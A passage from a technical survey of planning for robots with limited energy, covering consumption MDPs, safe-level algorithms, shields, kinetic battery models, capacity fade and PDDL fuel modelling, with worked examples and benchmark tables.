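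The formula does not include probabilities, because the agent must never run out of energy and so has to be ready for every possible outcome. A one-in-a-million current that sweeps a vehicle off course counts as much as a likely one, just as it would if an opponent controlled the water.

If v(s) is greater than K at a reload state, even a full store does not guarantee that the agent can get from there to a reload state again. The algorithm discards such a state, so it no longer counts as a place to refill. Discarding it can make other reload states useless, so the algorithm must recompute the values.

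Suppose an underwater vehicle with a capacity of 10 can use three docks on a river. From dock A, it can make a survey loop that costs 6 and ends back at A. From dock B, the current lets it travel only downstream to dock C, at a cost of 7. From C, it can return to A along the bank at a cost of 12. The algorithm first discards C, because the trip from there to A exceeds the vehicle's capacity. The next dock from B is then A, which is 7 + 12 = 19 units away, so the algorithm discards B as well. It keeps A because the vehicle can complete the survey loop and recharge there. A planner that stopped after the first pass would let the vehicle refill at B and then become stranded.

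Once the algorithm has no more reload states to discard, the minimum safe level is 0 at each remaining reload state and v(s) at every other state s. If v(s) exceeds the capacity, no level is safe at s. An agent never runs out if it starts at or above the minimum safe level and takes only actions that, whatever the outcome, leave it at or above the minimum for the state it reaches. The search robot needs at least 3 units whenever it is at the site.

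### Making progress without getting stranded

A robot that drives back and forth between the depot and the site is safe but never reaches its target. The second stage of the algorithm therefore computes, for each state, the smallest level p(s) from which the agent can stay safe and still have some chance of reaching the target.

An action may have several outcomes, and the agent hopes for one of them, h. If it gets h, it needs enough to continue towards the target. If it gets any other outcome, it only needs enough to stay safe. The action therefore requires

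cost of the action + max(p(h), the minimum safe levels of the other outcomes).

The algorithm chooses the action and hoped-for outcome that minimize this value. At the start, p equals the minimum safe level at the target and is infinite everywhere else.

The search robot's target is the situation in which it is at the site and has found the object. It then needs 3 units to get home. With a capacity of 8, the calculation is as follows.

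1. A search costs 2 and leaves the robot needing 3 units whether it succeeds or fails, so p(site) = 5.
2. The drive from the depot costs 3 and must leave 5 units, so the robot needs 8, which is exactly a full battery. It can collect this charge at the depot even if it arrives there empty, so p(depot) = 0.
3. A robot at the site with fewer than 5 units can drive home for 3 and try again, so p(site) falls to 3.

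Whenever p falls, the algorithm records the new value and the action that achieved it, and these records make up the strategy. At the site, the records are "from 3 units, drive home" and "from 5 units, search", and the robot follows the one with the highest threshold that its level meets. The same two thresholds work with a capacity of 10. The robot then arrives with 7 units, searches, and searches again if it has to, since it still has 5 units.

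With a capacity of 7, a full battery does not cover the 8 units in step 2, so a robot that leaves the depot has no chance of success. The algorithm then discards the depot as a reload state and repeats the calculation. Repeating it matters because a robot can have some chance of success without being certain to succeed. A robot that starts at the site with 7 units could search twice and still get home, which gives it a 3/4 chance of finding the object. After two failures, it could never search again. After discarding the depot, the algorithm correctly reports that no starting level at the site makes success certain.

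Once the algorithm has no more reload states to remove, the agent has some chance of reaching the target after every refill. There are finitely many reload states, so this chance is at least some fixed positive number q. The probability that the agent has still not reached the target after n refills is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero. The agent can start again after each success, so the argument also covers objectives that require repeated visits. If the agent has to reach the target only once, the algorithm just checks that it arrives with enough charge to stay safe afterwards.

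### Why a larger battery does not slow the planner down

Each loop costs energy, so the cheapest guaranteed way to a reload state never passes through the same state twice. The values v(s) therefore settle after at most as many rounds as there are states. The algorithm starts again only after it has discarded a reload state, which it can do at most once for each. For a model with S states, R of which are reload states, Blahoudek and colleagues prove that the values p(s) settle within

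R + (R + 1)(S − R + 1)

rounds. On a map with 2,500 cells and two chargers, this is 7,499 rounds, whether the battery holds 50 units or 5 million. A larger capacity only means adding and comparing longer numbers, so the running time is polynomial in the number of digits.

The strategy is also compact, because a state gains a threshold only when p falls there, so the number of rounds limits the number of thresholds. A conventional finite-state controller, which uses a separate memory state for each level instead of a counter, would need at least as many memory states as the capacity.

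In 2020, Blahoudek and colleagues presented this speed as an advantage over energy games, which had no known polynomial-time algorithm. The 2026 result on mean-payoff games removed that advantage for stores with a lower limit but no upper limit. The consumption algorithm is still simple, since it uses only addition and comparison, and it handles a capacity, random outcomes and a target together.

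Blahoudek, Cubuktepe and colleagues released the method as a Python program in *Fuel in Markov Decision Processes (FiMDP)* (2021). FiMDP can also handle missions written in temporal logic, such as "keep visiting the checkpoint and never enter the harbour", and can divide targets among a team so that each robot needs as little capacity as possible.

Blahoudek and colleagues compared the speed of FiMDP with that of Storm, a general-purpose program for analysing probabilistic models. They used 15 planning tasks for an underwater vehicle that had to keep returning to its targets. The vehicle moves on a square grid in up to eight directions, using either a weak or a strong move. A weak move uses little energy, but the current may carry the vehicle into a different cell. A strong move always succeeds but uses much more energy. The grids were 10, 20 and 50 cells wide, with energy capacities of 1,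 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the width. Storm analysed an expanded model in which each state includes the energy level.

FiMDP was faster than Storm on all but the small problems, where Storm benefited from its efficient C++ code. FiMDP's running time did not grow with the capacity. The expanded model was still practical with a capacity of 500, since even the slowest runs on the largest grid took only around ten seconds. FiMDP's advantage matters more for a battery with many thousands of levels. Storm is more versatile, because it can compute the probability that a mission succeeds, while FiMDP determines only whether the agent can make success certain.

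### Reaching the target sooner

A robot that is certain to succeed may still take a very long time. If each search had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the search robot's thresholds would be the same and it would still find the object with probability 1, but with a capacity of 8 it would need a million trips on average.

Blahoudek and colleagues simulated the basic strategy for the underwater vehicle 10,000 times, with 10,000 steps in each run, and the vehicle never reached its target. The basic algorithm picks the action that needs the least energy, regardless of how likely the intended outcome is. It may therefore choose a weak move that uses little energy but relies on a rare current to carry the vehicle the right way.

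One of the two remedies Blahoudek and colleagues propose, the goal-leaning heuristic, chooses between actions that require the same amount of the resource. In their example, two actions each require 2 units. The first always reaches the target in two steps. The second does so with a chance of 1 in 10 and otherwise sends the agent back to recharge, so it takes 20 steps on average. The basic algorithm may pick either action, while the heuristic picks the one whose desired outcome is more likely.

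If the unreliable action needs only 1 unit, there is no tie and the goal-leaning heuristic selects that action. The threshold heuristic avoids this by first ignoring every hoped-for outcome with a probability below a user-set threshold θ. It then repeats the calculation without this restriction to find actions for levels at which the agent has nothing better. The resulting strategy takes the reliable action with 2 units or more and the unreliable one only with 1 unit. It needs 2 steps on average from a level of 2, and 3.8 from a level of 1. Neither heuristic weakens the guarantees, because both change only which of several valid actions the agent takes.

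The table gives results for a vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with one reload state and one target, from 10,000 runs of each strategy.

| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Basic | more than 200 |
| Goal-leaning | 51.27 |
| Goal-leaning, θ = 0.3 | 19.53 |
| Goal-leaning, θ = 0.5 | 15.00 |

In the tool paper's test, no run with the basic strategy reached the target within 200 steps. The goal-leaning strategy took about 124 steps, and adding a threshold of θ = 0.1 reduced this to 62. Part of the gain comes from using more energy. At θ = 0.5, the vehicle almost always used the strong moves, which use more energy.

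The best threshold depends on the map, and neither heuristic always finds the fastest strategy. In a small counterexample, both produce a strategy that takes 2⅔ steps on average, although another takes 2. Blahoudek and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for finding the fastest safe strategy in a consumption MDP.

More is known about saving energy in models without chance. *Minimizing Running Costs in Consumption Systems* (Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues, 2014) studies an agent that must visit certain states infinitely often while using as little energy per step as possible. It shows how to compute a description of the best controller in polynomial time. In one example, the best controller visits a low-consumption state exactly K − 10 times between refills, which it can do with a simple counter.

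Sometimes the best controller needs unlimited memory. Suppose a patrol robot uses 1 unit of energy per step while waiting at its charger, and a visit to its checkpoint takes two steps of 5 units each. If it waits n steps between visits, it uses an average of (n + 10)/(n + 2) units per step, which is 1.8 for n = 8 and 1.08 for n = 98. The long-run average falls to exactly 1 only if the waits keep growing without limit. This satisfies the formal objective but is a poor way to patrol. A designer would do better to fix the longest acceptable gap between visits and accept slightly higher average energy use.

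### When the model is uncertain

The guarantee holds only if every refill is full and the map and costs are correct. With a capacity of 8, the search robot gets home with nothing left, so it runs out before reaching the depot if the drive home takes 4 units instead of 3, or if someone unplugs it at 7 units. A planner can protect against higher costs by assuming them from the start. Allowing 4 units each way raises the capacity needed for a trip with one search to 10.

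The energy needed for a move can also vary at random, provided that the planner can list the possible amounts. FiMDP includes a model of an electric car in Manhattan, between 42nd and 116th Streets, in which each stretch of road has three possible amounts based on traffic data. The model represents each amount by an extra state between two junctions. The algorithm ensures that the car has enough charge for the highest amount, but the car could still run out if traffic is worse than anything in the model.

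Partial refills are harder to handle because a charger that adds a fixed amount per visit turns the problem back into one with gains and losses, like the energy games in the previous section. The model does not include charging time unless the designer adds it.

Errors in the probabilities are much less dangerous than leaving a possible outcome, such as a current or a blocked road, out of the model. This is because the minimum safe levels and the guarantee of eventual success depend only on which outcomes are possible. If the robot's searches succeeded one time in ten instead of one in two, its strategy would be the same.

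#### Outcomes with unknown probabilities

The probability of some events, such as a worker pushing a vehicle aside, may be unknown. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines chance with an opponent. Each action leads, with known probabilities, to one of several sets of states, and the opponent then picks a state from that set.

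In one example, a warehouse vehicle drives from warehouse 2 towards a charger at warehouse 7. It reaches warehouse 7 with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up at warehouse 6, but in either case a person may divert it to warehouse 5. Suppose its chance of completing its task is 0.9 from warehouse 7, 0.8 from warehouse 6 and 0.85 from warehouse 5. The planner treats the person as an opponent who minimises this chance and would therefore divert the vehicle from 7 but not from 6. This gives the move a value of 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. The planner picks the action with the highest value in each state.

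This method finds the highest probability of success that can be guaranteed, even when success is not certain. It includes the battery level in each state, so the model again grows with the capacity. Yin and colleagues shrink the model by first removing states that the vehicle lacks the energy to reach and actions that it can never have enough energy to take. They keep an action if the vehicle would have enough energy for it after arriving by the route that uses the least energy, so the expanded model must still exclude that action at lower battery levels.

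The method was tested on networks of 4 to 16 warehouses with several vehicles. For 4 warehouses, pruning reduced the model from 858 to 275 states and the computing time from 0.52 to 0.22 seconds. For 16, it reduced the model from 15,906 to 6,618 states, but the computing time fell only from 247 to 193 seconds. Pruning never changed the guaranteed probability of success, which was between 0.80 and 0.89 for all network sizes. The rapid growth in computing time suggests that the method suits small sites better than large ones.

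Their definition of safety is also weaker than that of Blahoudek and colleagues. A vehicle must never begin an action without enough charge to complete it, but it may stop anywhere, so it does not need enough charge to get back. Under this rule, the search robot with a capacity of 7 could drive to the site, search twice and stop there with an empty battery. It would find the object with probability 3/4. This rule may suit a disposable probe, but it does not suit a robot that has to work again the next day.

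#### Uncertain positions

A robot with a poor position sensor may not know what state it is in. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) extends minimum safe levels to this case. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives only clues about its state. The robot keeps a list of all the states it could be in, and the algorithm computes a threshold for each list and action.

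The threshold for a list can be higher than for any single state on it. Suppose the robot is in a corridor, 3 units from a charger, but does not know whether the charger is to its left or right. If it knew the direction, 3 units would be enough, but it may first go the wrong way and need more.

The thresholds form a shield, a filter that blocks any action that could exhaust the battery or leave the robot without a sure way to reach its goal safely. The shield allows every action that a safe and successful strategy might take, and another planner chooses among them. The robot must be able to read its battery level and recognise when it is at a charger. If the battery gauge is slightly inaccurate, rounding its reading down is enough.

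In principle, the number of lists doubles with every additional state, so computing a shield can take exponential time. The computation was practical in the tests because the position sensor was never off by more than one cell, which left at most five possible cells at a time. It took 11 seconds for an 8-by-8 grid and 494 seconds for a 20-by-20 grid.

Ajdarów and colleagues combined the shield with POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures before each decision. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the vehicle never ran out and the percentage in which it reached its goal in the time allowed.

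| Test | Never ran out, with shield | Reached goal, with shield | Never ran out, no shield | Reached goal, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater, 8 × 8 | 100 | 98 | 61 | 60 |
| Underwater, 12 × 12 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 7 |
| Underwater, 16 × 16 | 100 | 87 | 4 | 3 |
| Underwater, 20 × 20 | 100 | 87 | 6 | 5 |
| Car in Manhattan | 100 | 50 | 99 | 56 |

On the grids, the shield helped the vehicle reach its goal as well as survive, because the planner no longer wasted simulations on routes that were bound to fail. The comparison somewhat favors the shield, because POMCP without it ignored the battery level and was penalized no more for running out than for failing to reach the goal for any other reason. A planner with a heavy penalty for running out might have done better.

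The car in Manhattan reached its destination 6 percentage points less often with the shield than without it. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute this to a quick route with a small risk of running out of energy, which only the unshielded planner takes. This is plausible, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 runs with the shield and 100 without.

### Checking a controller instead of computing one

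Engineers often write a controller themselves and then want to check whether it is good enough. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate such checks in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* and insert the results into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. One of their test cases is a mail robot that serves eight offices and charges at a ninth location, Office 0. Its battery holds 20 units, each move uses 1, and the charger adds 4 units per step.

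At each step, the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring office, with equal probability for each option. The requirements allow it to run out of charge, but the probability of running out in any given office must be below 0.5. The robot must also make more than 8 moves on average before it runs out, and there must be at least one possible sequence of events in which it does not get stuck.

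Yan and colleagues confirmed with the model checker PRISM that all eight offices met the limit of 0.5. The engineers' diagram of the controller has 8 states and 11 transitions, but the full model, which includes the robot's position and battery level, has 643,972 states. Each office took about 40 seconds to check.

These requirements are weak, because a robot that was certain to run out somewhere, with a probability of 1/8 for each office, would easily meet the limit of 0.5. Computing a strategy could give a much stronger guarantee. Each move uses 1 unit, so the minimum safe level at an office is its distance from Office 0. If the corridors run in both directions and connect all nine locations, no office is more than 8 moves from the charger. A robot that always charged to 20 units could therefore visit any office and return. It would never run out if it turned back in time, though it might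 have to recharge between collecting a letter and delivering it.

Checking works even for controllers and chargers that do not fit the consumption model. PRISM can follow the battery through each 4-unit charging step, including those that the robot cuts short, whereas the consumption algorithm works only if the robot stays until its battery is full. When engineers change the controller, the system of Yan and colleagues can repeat the checks and replace the old results in the assurance case. If a check fails, however, the engineers have to find the cause and repair the controller themselves.

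## How real batteries differ from tanks

The mail robot model represents the robot's battery as a single number from 0 to 20, as if it were a fuel tank. Real batteries differ from tanks in three ways that matter to a planner. Some of the charge in a battery may not be usable yet. Part of that charge becomes usable if the battery rests, which is why a phone that has shut down for lack of power sometimes works again after a pause. A battery's capacity also shrinks with repeated recharging.

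The first two effects have the same cause. A battery delivers charge through a chemical reaction at its electrodes. Under a heavy load, the reaction uses up the ions near an electrode faster than others can arrive from the interior. The battery then stops delivering current with charge still inside it. While the battery rests, the ions spread out again.

### Two connected tanks

The kinetic battery model, which Manwell and McGowan developed in 1993 for lead-acid batteries, replaces the single tank with two tanks and a valve between them. One tank contains the available charge x, which the agent can use at once. The other contains the bound charge y, which must first flow through the valve. The available tank has width c, a number between 0 and 1, and the bound tank has width 1 − c, so the charge stands at heights x/c and y/(1 − c). Charge flows from the higher level to the lower one, at a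 rate proportional to the difference. When the agent draws a current i(t), the charges change as follows:

dx/dt = −i(t) + p(y/(1 − c) − x/c)

dy/dt = −p(y/(1 − c) − x/c).

The constant p describes how easily charge passes through the valve. A full battery with capacity C has x = cC and y = (1 − c)C. The battery stops working when x reaches zero, whatever the value of y.

Planning models usually advance in steps. Boker, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, in *Battery Transition Systems*, therefore use a discrete form. If an action changes the charge by w, which is negative when the action uses charge, then

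x′ = x + w + f and y′ = y − f, where f = k(y/(1 − c) − x/c).

The agent can take the action only if x′ is above zero. The flow constant k is p times the length of a step, and it must be less than c(1 − c). During an idle step, the difference between the two heights shrinks to 1 − k/(c(1 − c)) times its previous value. If k were larger than c(1 − c), this factor would be negative and the lower height would end the step above the higher one, which cannot happen in the continuous model. A modeller can always meet the condition by choosing shorter steps.

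For example, let c = 1/2 and k = 1/8, so that a quarter of the difference between y and x flows across in each step. A battery starts at (16, 16), meaning 16 units available and 16 bound. The agent draws 12 units, which leaves (4, 16). If it immediately tries to draw 8 more, 3 units flow in during the step, and the available charge would be 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, so the draw fails even though the battery contains 20 units.

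If the agent rests for one step instead, the same 3 units flow across and the battery is at (7, 13). A draw of 8 then succeeds, because another 1.5 units flow in and 7 + 1.5 − 8 = 0.5. Resting moves charge within the battery without adding any. However long the agent rests after the first draw, the battery only approaches (10, 10), so it can never supply 10 units in a single step.

### How accurate is the kinetic model?

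In *Which battery model to use?*, Jongerden and Haverkort compared the kinetic model with Dualfoil, a program that simulates the chemistry of a lithium-ion battery. Dualfoil solves six coupled differential equations and needs more than 50 settings, such as the thickness of the electrodes. Researchers often use it in place of laboratory measurements. The comparison used loads from a Compaq Itsy pocket computer. The table shows how many minutes the battery lasts under four of the steady loads.

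| Load (mA) | Dualfoil | Kinetic model | Single tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 628 | 26 | 24.9 | 64.3 |
| 222.7 | 140.9 | 139.9 | 181.3 |
| 28 | 1,278 | 1,401 | 1,442 |
| 3 | 12,285 | 13,417 | 13,458 |

At the heaviest load, the single tank lasts about two and a half times as long as the simulated battery. At the lightest load, the tank and the kinetic model nearly agree, and both overestimate how long the battery lasts. Across all tests, the kinetic model's error was at most about 10% for steady loads and 5% for varying ones. Jongerden and Haverkort give a maximum deviation of 7% between the kinetic model and a diffusion model, which is equivalent to an endless row of connected tanks, but Boker and colleagues cite that figure as the deviation from electrochemical models.

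In every row of the table, the single tank outlasts the kinetic model by 39 to 41 minutes, because the kinetic model's available tank runs dry while its bound tank still holds charge. Under a steady current I, the gap between the two levels grows until the flow through the valve makes both levels fall at the same rate, which happens when the gap is (1 − c)I/p. The charge left in the bound tank is then (1 − c)²I/p. The load would use this charge in a time of (1 − c)²/p, which is about 41 minutes for this battery at any current. That error hardly matters over nine days, but it is serious on a half-hour trip.

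The tests also show recovery. Under a continuous 628 mA load, the Dualfoil battery lasts 26 minutes. If it rests for 6.5 minutes after the first 19.5, it supplies the load for a total of 29.9 minutes, excluding the rest. The kinetic model predicts 29.8 minutes.

Battery life also depends on the order of tasks. In one pair of tests, the computer ran the same series of tasks in opposite orders. Dualfoil predicts that the battery lasts 135 minutes if the heaviest tasks come early and 109 if they come late. The kinetic model gives 132 and 108, while a single-tank model gives 171 for either order. Running the heavy tasks early helps because the battery still has plenty of available charge for them, and the lighter tasks that follow give bound charge time to become available.

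Jongerden and Haverkort found that when a load varies faster than about once every 100 seconds, a battery responds as if the load were constant at its average, so only breaks of minutes or longer are worth planning. They also warn against judging a schedule by a single pattern of use. When a load switches on and off slowly, a small change in the battery's parameters can decide whether the battery lasts until the next rest, and these parameters vary even between batteries of the same type.

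*Modeling battery cells under discharge using kinetic and stochastic battery models* (2016) quotes a less favourable view, that the model gives a good intuition for recovery but needs several additions before it suits mobile computers. But the pocket-computer tests suggest that the basic version is good enough for predicting lifetimes.

Since loads are often uncertain, the useful result may be the probability that the battery runs out. *Stochastic Hybrid Automata for Power Profile Modeling in Energy Systems* (Willemsen, Remke and Hurink, 2026) models a full 200 watt-hour home battery that must supply 30 watts for two hours, 20 watts for a random time of about an hour, and then 30 watts for a random time between two and five hours. If the battery is modeled as a single tank, it runs out in about 34% of cases. In a kinetic model with 80% of the capacity available at the start, this rises to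 40%. For a second load pattern, in which two appliances switch on and off independently, the risk rises from 62% to 67%.

The kinetic model is more realistic than the tank but takes longer to analyse. A million simulated runs of the first pattern took 2.7 seconds with the tank and 136 seconds with the kinetic model. Of the three programs in the study, only the one that relies on simulation produced results for the kinetic model. The other two, which calculate probabilities or upper limits on them without simulating individual runs, handled only the tank.

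### When it pays to waste energy

Boker and colleagues define a battery transition system as a graph of states and actions with a kinetic battery. They show that an agent in such a system may have to waste energy to reach its goal.

In their example, the battery starts at (16, 16) with the same constants as before, and the last action before the goal uses 17 units. The agent cannot take that action immediately, because only 16 units are available and none flow in. But it can first follow a loop that uses 12 units, then 1 more, and then gains 12. The battery goes from (16, 16) to (4, 16), (6, 13) and finally (19.75, 11.25). The loop uses a net 1 unit of energy but raises the available charge by 3.75. The agent can now take the last action, which leaves 0.625 units available.

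The detour works because drawing charge early lowers the available level, so bound charge flows into the available store before the agent recharges. A planner that treats the battery as a tank would have no reason to take a loop that loses energy.

The example assumes that the battery is not full at (16, 16). If it were, the available tank could never hold more than 16 units and no detour would help. Neither the original kinetic model nor battery transition systems put an upper limit on charge. *Recharging Probably Keeps Batteries Alive* (2015) adds capacity limits to the kinetic model, along with random charging and discharging, and engineers have since used the model to schedule satellites.

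#### Deciding whether a goal is reachable

A program looking for ways to exhaust a single tank with a lower limit but no upper limit can restrict its search to memoryless behaviour. Boker and colleagues prove that this shortcut fails for batteries by giving a system in which each memoryless choice is safe, but going round a loop and then taking the other branch exhausts the available charge.

The search space is also infinite, because the same total can be split between the two tanks in infinitely many ways. Standard methods for infinite systems rank the states from better to worse, and they are guaranteed to finish only if no sequence of states can keep getting worse forever. A battery can produce such a sequence. Suppose an agent starts at (1, 1) and repeats a loop that gains 1 unit and then uses 1. After one lap the battery is at (0.75, 1.25), and after two it is at (0.6875, 1.3125). The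 total stays at 2, but each lap leaves slightly less available charge, so each state is slightly worse than the one before.

Boker and colleagues found a way round this with three observations:

- If the total charge is high enough, the split between the tanks no longer matters and the battery can be treated as a single tank.
- Of two batteries with the same total charge, the one with more available charge can do everything the other can.
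- Repeating a loop that neither gains nor loses energy brings the battery ever closer to a fixed split, which does not depend on how it started. In the example, this is 2/3 available and 4/3 bound.

The algorithm builds a tree of the situations the agent can reach and keeps it finite in two ways. It stops following a branch when the charge is high enough to use the tank model, or when the branch returns to an earlier state with the same total charge and no more available charge. If the branch returns with more available charge, the algorithm skips to the limit of the loop instead of following each repetition.

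The algorithm decides whether the agent can reach a target, visit it infinitely often or carry out a mission written in temporal logic. Its memory use is polynomial in the number of states and the size of the energy amounts, and therefore exponential in the number of digits in those amounts. The corresponding problems for a single tank with only a floor take polynomial time. The battery problem also takes polynomial time if the designer can choose the starting charge, because a large enough charge makes the battery behave like a tank. The results cover an agent that controls every move, and Boker and colleagues leave games against an opponent to future work.

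#### A robot that fails the cheaper trip

Boker and colleagues apply the method to a small robot on a 4-by-4 grid, with some squares in sunlight and some in shade. The robot gains 12 units of energy when it stands still in the sun and 1 when it crosses hard ground there. In the shade, it uses 12 units to cross hard ground and 15 to cross soft ground. Its control program limits it to two steps in a row in the sun.

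The robot starts in the sun at (16, 16) and has to reach a square on the far side of a shaded area. Its best route has four steps.

| Step | Change | Available | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in the sun | +12 | 28 | 16 |
| Cross hard ground in the sun | +1 | 26 | 19 |
| Cross hard ground in the shade | −12 | 12.25 | 20.75 |
| Cross soft ground in the shade | −15 | −0.625 | 18.625 |

The trip uses 14 units overall and would leave 18 in the battery, but the robot fails on the last step. Elsewhere on the grid, a single move across soft, shaded ground uses 15 units but succeeds, leaving the battery at (1, 16). If a robot with a single tank can complete a trip that loses 15 units, it can also complete any trip that loses 14 and on which the level never dips below its final value.

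The longer trip fails because the robot gains its energy too early. Some of the new charge drains into the bound tank, and then the two heavy draws come in a row. If the terrain allowed the same four changes in the order −12, +12, +1, −15, the robot would arrive with 2.5 units available. Waiting in the shade before the last step does not help, because it uses 5 units while only about 2 flow in.

### Capacity fade and a drone on a wind farm

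Batteries also wear out, a third difference that the kinetic model leaves out. In one set of measurements, a lithium-ion battery's capacity fell from 1.85 to 1.55 ampere-hours over its first 80 discharges, a loss of 16%. Other estimates of the rate of loss are much lower, at around 20% over 1,000 discharges. A planner can assume a smaller capacity to allow for wear, and some fleet schedulers also try to slow it.

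Zhao, Osborne and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics*, studied how capacity fade affects a long mission. A drone has to inspect a 6-by-6 grid of wind turbines, spaced 500 metres apart, from a base in the middle. Each inspection takes 15 minutes and each recharge about an hour and a half. Battery capacity falls by about 0.2% per recharge, in line with the faster of the two rates.

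The model also accounts for the drop in a battery's voltage as it empties, which means the drone has to draw more current to get the same power. In calm air, an inspection uses 3.6 ampere-hours when the battery is nearly full, 4.0 in the middle of its range and 4.5 when it is nearly empty.

The drone follows a fixed route. Before it takes off, flies to a turbine or starts an inspection, it predicts how much charge it will have after the inspection. If the predicted charge is below a threshold, it returns to base to recharge. The wind may change between calm and strong before each action, and strong wind raises the power the drone needs. A mission fails if the battery runs out or if even a full charge is no longer enough for the next inspection.

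Zhao and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability of success for a new battery of 11 ampere-hours.

| Threshold | Chance that the wind changes | Probability of success | Average minutes | Average recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 4,700 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 3,886 | 34.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 7,483 | 72.2 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 5,622 | 53.1 |

Lowering the threshold by five percentage points saves time but makes about one mission in ten fail. The true saving is smaller than the one in the table, because the averages include failed missions that ended early.

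Zhao and colleagues also tried simple models with no fade and a constant voltage. When that voltage is high, the simple model predicts certain success with any battery above about 8.4 ampere-hours. In the full model, the probability of success falls again between 12 and 13 ampere-hours. This happens because a drone with a slightly larger battery sometimes predicts that it has enough charge for one more inspection on the same trip, and then a worn battery, a low voltage and a strong wind together use up its reserve.

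In one such run, with a battery of 12.8 ampere-hours, the wind picks up after 22 recharges. The drone still predicts that it will stay above 30%, so it carries out the inspection. It gets back to base but runs out of charge while landing. Without fade or the drop in voltage, it would have landed safely, so the simple models do not capture this risk. Raising the threshold removes the risk.

For batteries below 13 ampere-hours, the simple models also misjudge the length of the mission, with errors ranging from 500 minutes too short to 1,500 minutes too long. These figures show how large the errors can be, but they are not forecasts for a real wind farm, because the model has only two wind speeds and three voltage levels, and Zhao and colleagues estimated each action's energy use from typical specifications.

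### Switching between several batteries

A machine with several batteries can let some recover while another supplies the load. Several small batteries used one at a time deliver less than one large battery with the same total capacity. Switching between them extremely fast would make up the difference in theory, but each switch loses a little energy. A common compromise, known as "best of n", is to switch at fixed intervals to the battery with the most charge.

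Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2012), in *Plan-based Policies for Efficient Multiple Battery Load Management*, looked for a strategy that switches less often. They generated random load patterns and used the kinetic model to plan when to switch for each one. Their planner varies its time step from a hundredth of a minute to a minute, taking long steps when little is happening and short ones when a battery is almost empty. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the load and each battery's charge, to imitate these plans so that it could handle loads not known in advance.

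Even perfect switching leaves much of the charge unused under heavy loads. Two small batteries of 5.5 ampere-minutes each can supply 250 mA for at most 12.16 minutes, which uses only 3.04 of their 11 ampere-minutes. The planner achieved 12.14 minutes. In a simulation with eight batteries of 11 ampere-minutes each, the theoretical limit at the same load was 310.6 minutes, with 31,072 switches. The planner's schedule lasted 307.6 minutes with 485 switches, and the decision tree matched that lifetime with 992 switches.

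Fox and colleagues also tested the strategy on two real 6-volt lead-acid batteries, using ten load patterns that alternated between 0.2 and 0.3 amperes. The batteries lasted about 10.7 hours on average, compared with 9.7 under the best-of-two rule, a gain of 10%. The number of switches fell from an average of 651 to 58. These switch counts exclude two early runs in which the best-of-two rule could switch only every five minutes.

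The gain in lifetime varied from 0.3% to 41% between load patterns. The 41% looks like an outlier, and without it the average gain would be about 7%. Fox and colleagues had expected fewer switches but hardly any gain, because in simulation the best-of-two rule was already within 1% of the optimum. The kinetic model therefore does not explain why the real batteries lasted longer. Energy lost in switching cannot be the whole reason, since the batteries also lasted longer under the new strategy in the two early runs, where the best-of-two rule switched only 73 and 81 times.

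Measuring the charge was harder than planning with it. The controller had to estimate the available charge from a noisy voltage reading, and its estimates were sometimes negative. When they were, a safety rule made it switch batteries. In one run, this caused at least 90 of the 158 switches.

### When a tank model is enough

Zhao and colleagues consider a simple energy model adequate when the battery holds far more than the whole mission needs, so that the robot never has to recharge and the voltage stays fairly steady. The kinetic model gives a more precise rule by limiting how much charge can be present but unusable. If a battery starts rested and the load never exceeds I, the gap between the two levels never exceeds (1 − c)I/p, so the battery cannot cut out while it holds more than (1 − c)²I/p. A planner can treat the battery as a single tank and set its minimum charge to this amount instead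 of zero.

The reserve for the pocket computer's battery is 41 minutes' worth of the heaviest load. That is 0.3% of the capacity if the heaviest load is 3 mA, 3% if it is 28 mA and 64% if it is 628 mA. Treating the battery as a tank with a margin therefore suits a sensor that uses little power for weeks, but would leave most of the battery unused in a machine that drains it within an hour.

With such a reserve, a planner can still use the fast algorithm for consumption MDPs, provided that the robot stays at the charger until both the available and bound tanks are full. The planner should also use the capacity the battery will have at the end of its service. A battery that loses 0.2% of its capacity with each recharge will have lost about 18% after 100 recharges. A further margin of 10% would cover the kinetic model's error at light loads.

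If the heavy loads are short, the reserve is larger than necessary, because the two levels never get so far apart. It may then be worth tracking both tanks, which also lets the planner choose a better order for the tasks. For the pocket computer, the order made a difference of 26 minutes.

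## Tanks and batteries in planning languages and schedulers

A battery that behaves like a tank is easy to model for a general-purpose planner, a program that searches for plans for any problem written in a standard language. That language is usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL file lists the available actions and the conditions and effects of each. In 2003, Maria Fox and Derek Long published PDDL 2.1, which added numbers and durations to a language that had mostly been used to describe true-or-false facts.

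### A store in PDDL

Here are two actions for a vehicle with a fuel tank:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                     (>= (level ?v) (cost ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (not (at ?v ?from)) (at ?v ?to)
               (decrease (level ?v) (cost ?from ?to))))

(:action refuel
  :parameters (?v ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?place) (station ?place))
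  :effect (assign (level ?v) (capacity ?v)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for particular vehicles and places. In PDDL the operator comes first, so the third condition of `drive` requires the level to be at least the fuel needed for the road. The `refuel` action sets the level to capacity, as a reload state does.

If a refill always delivers 4 units, its effect is `(increase (level ?v) 4)`. Adding the condition `(<= (+ (level ?v) 4) (capacity ?v))` gives the store a strict upper bound. For a saturating bound, the modeller can add a second refill action that applies when 4 units would not fit and sets the level to capacity.

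In these actions the level changes in a single jump. In the continuous version, it changes while the vehicle drives:

```
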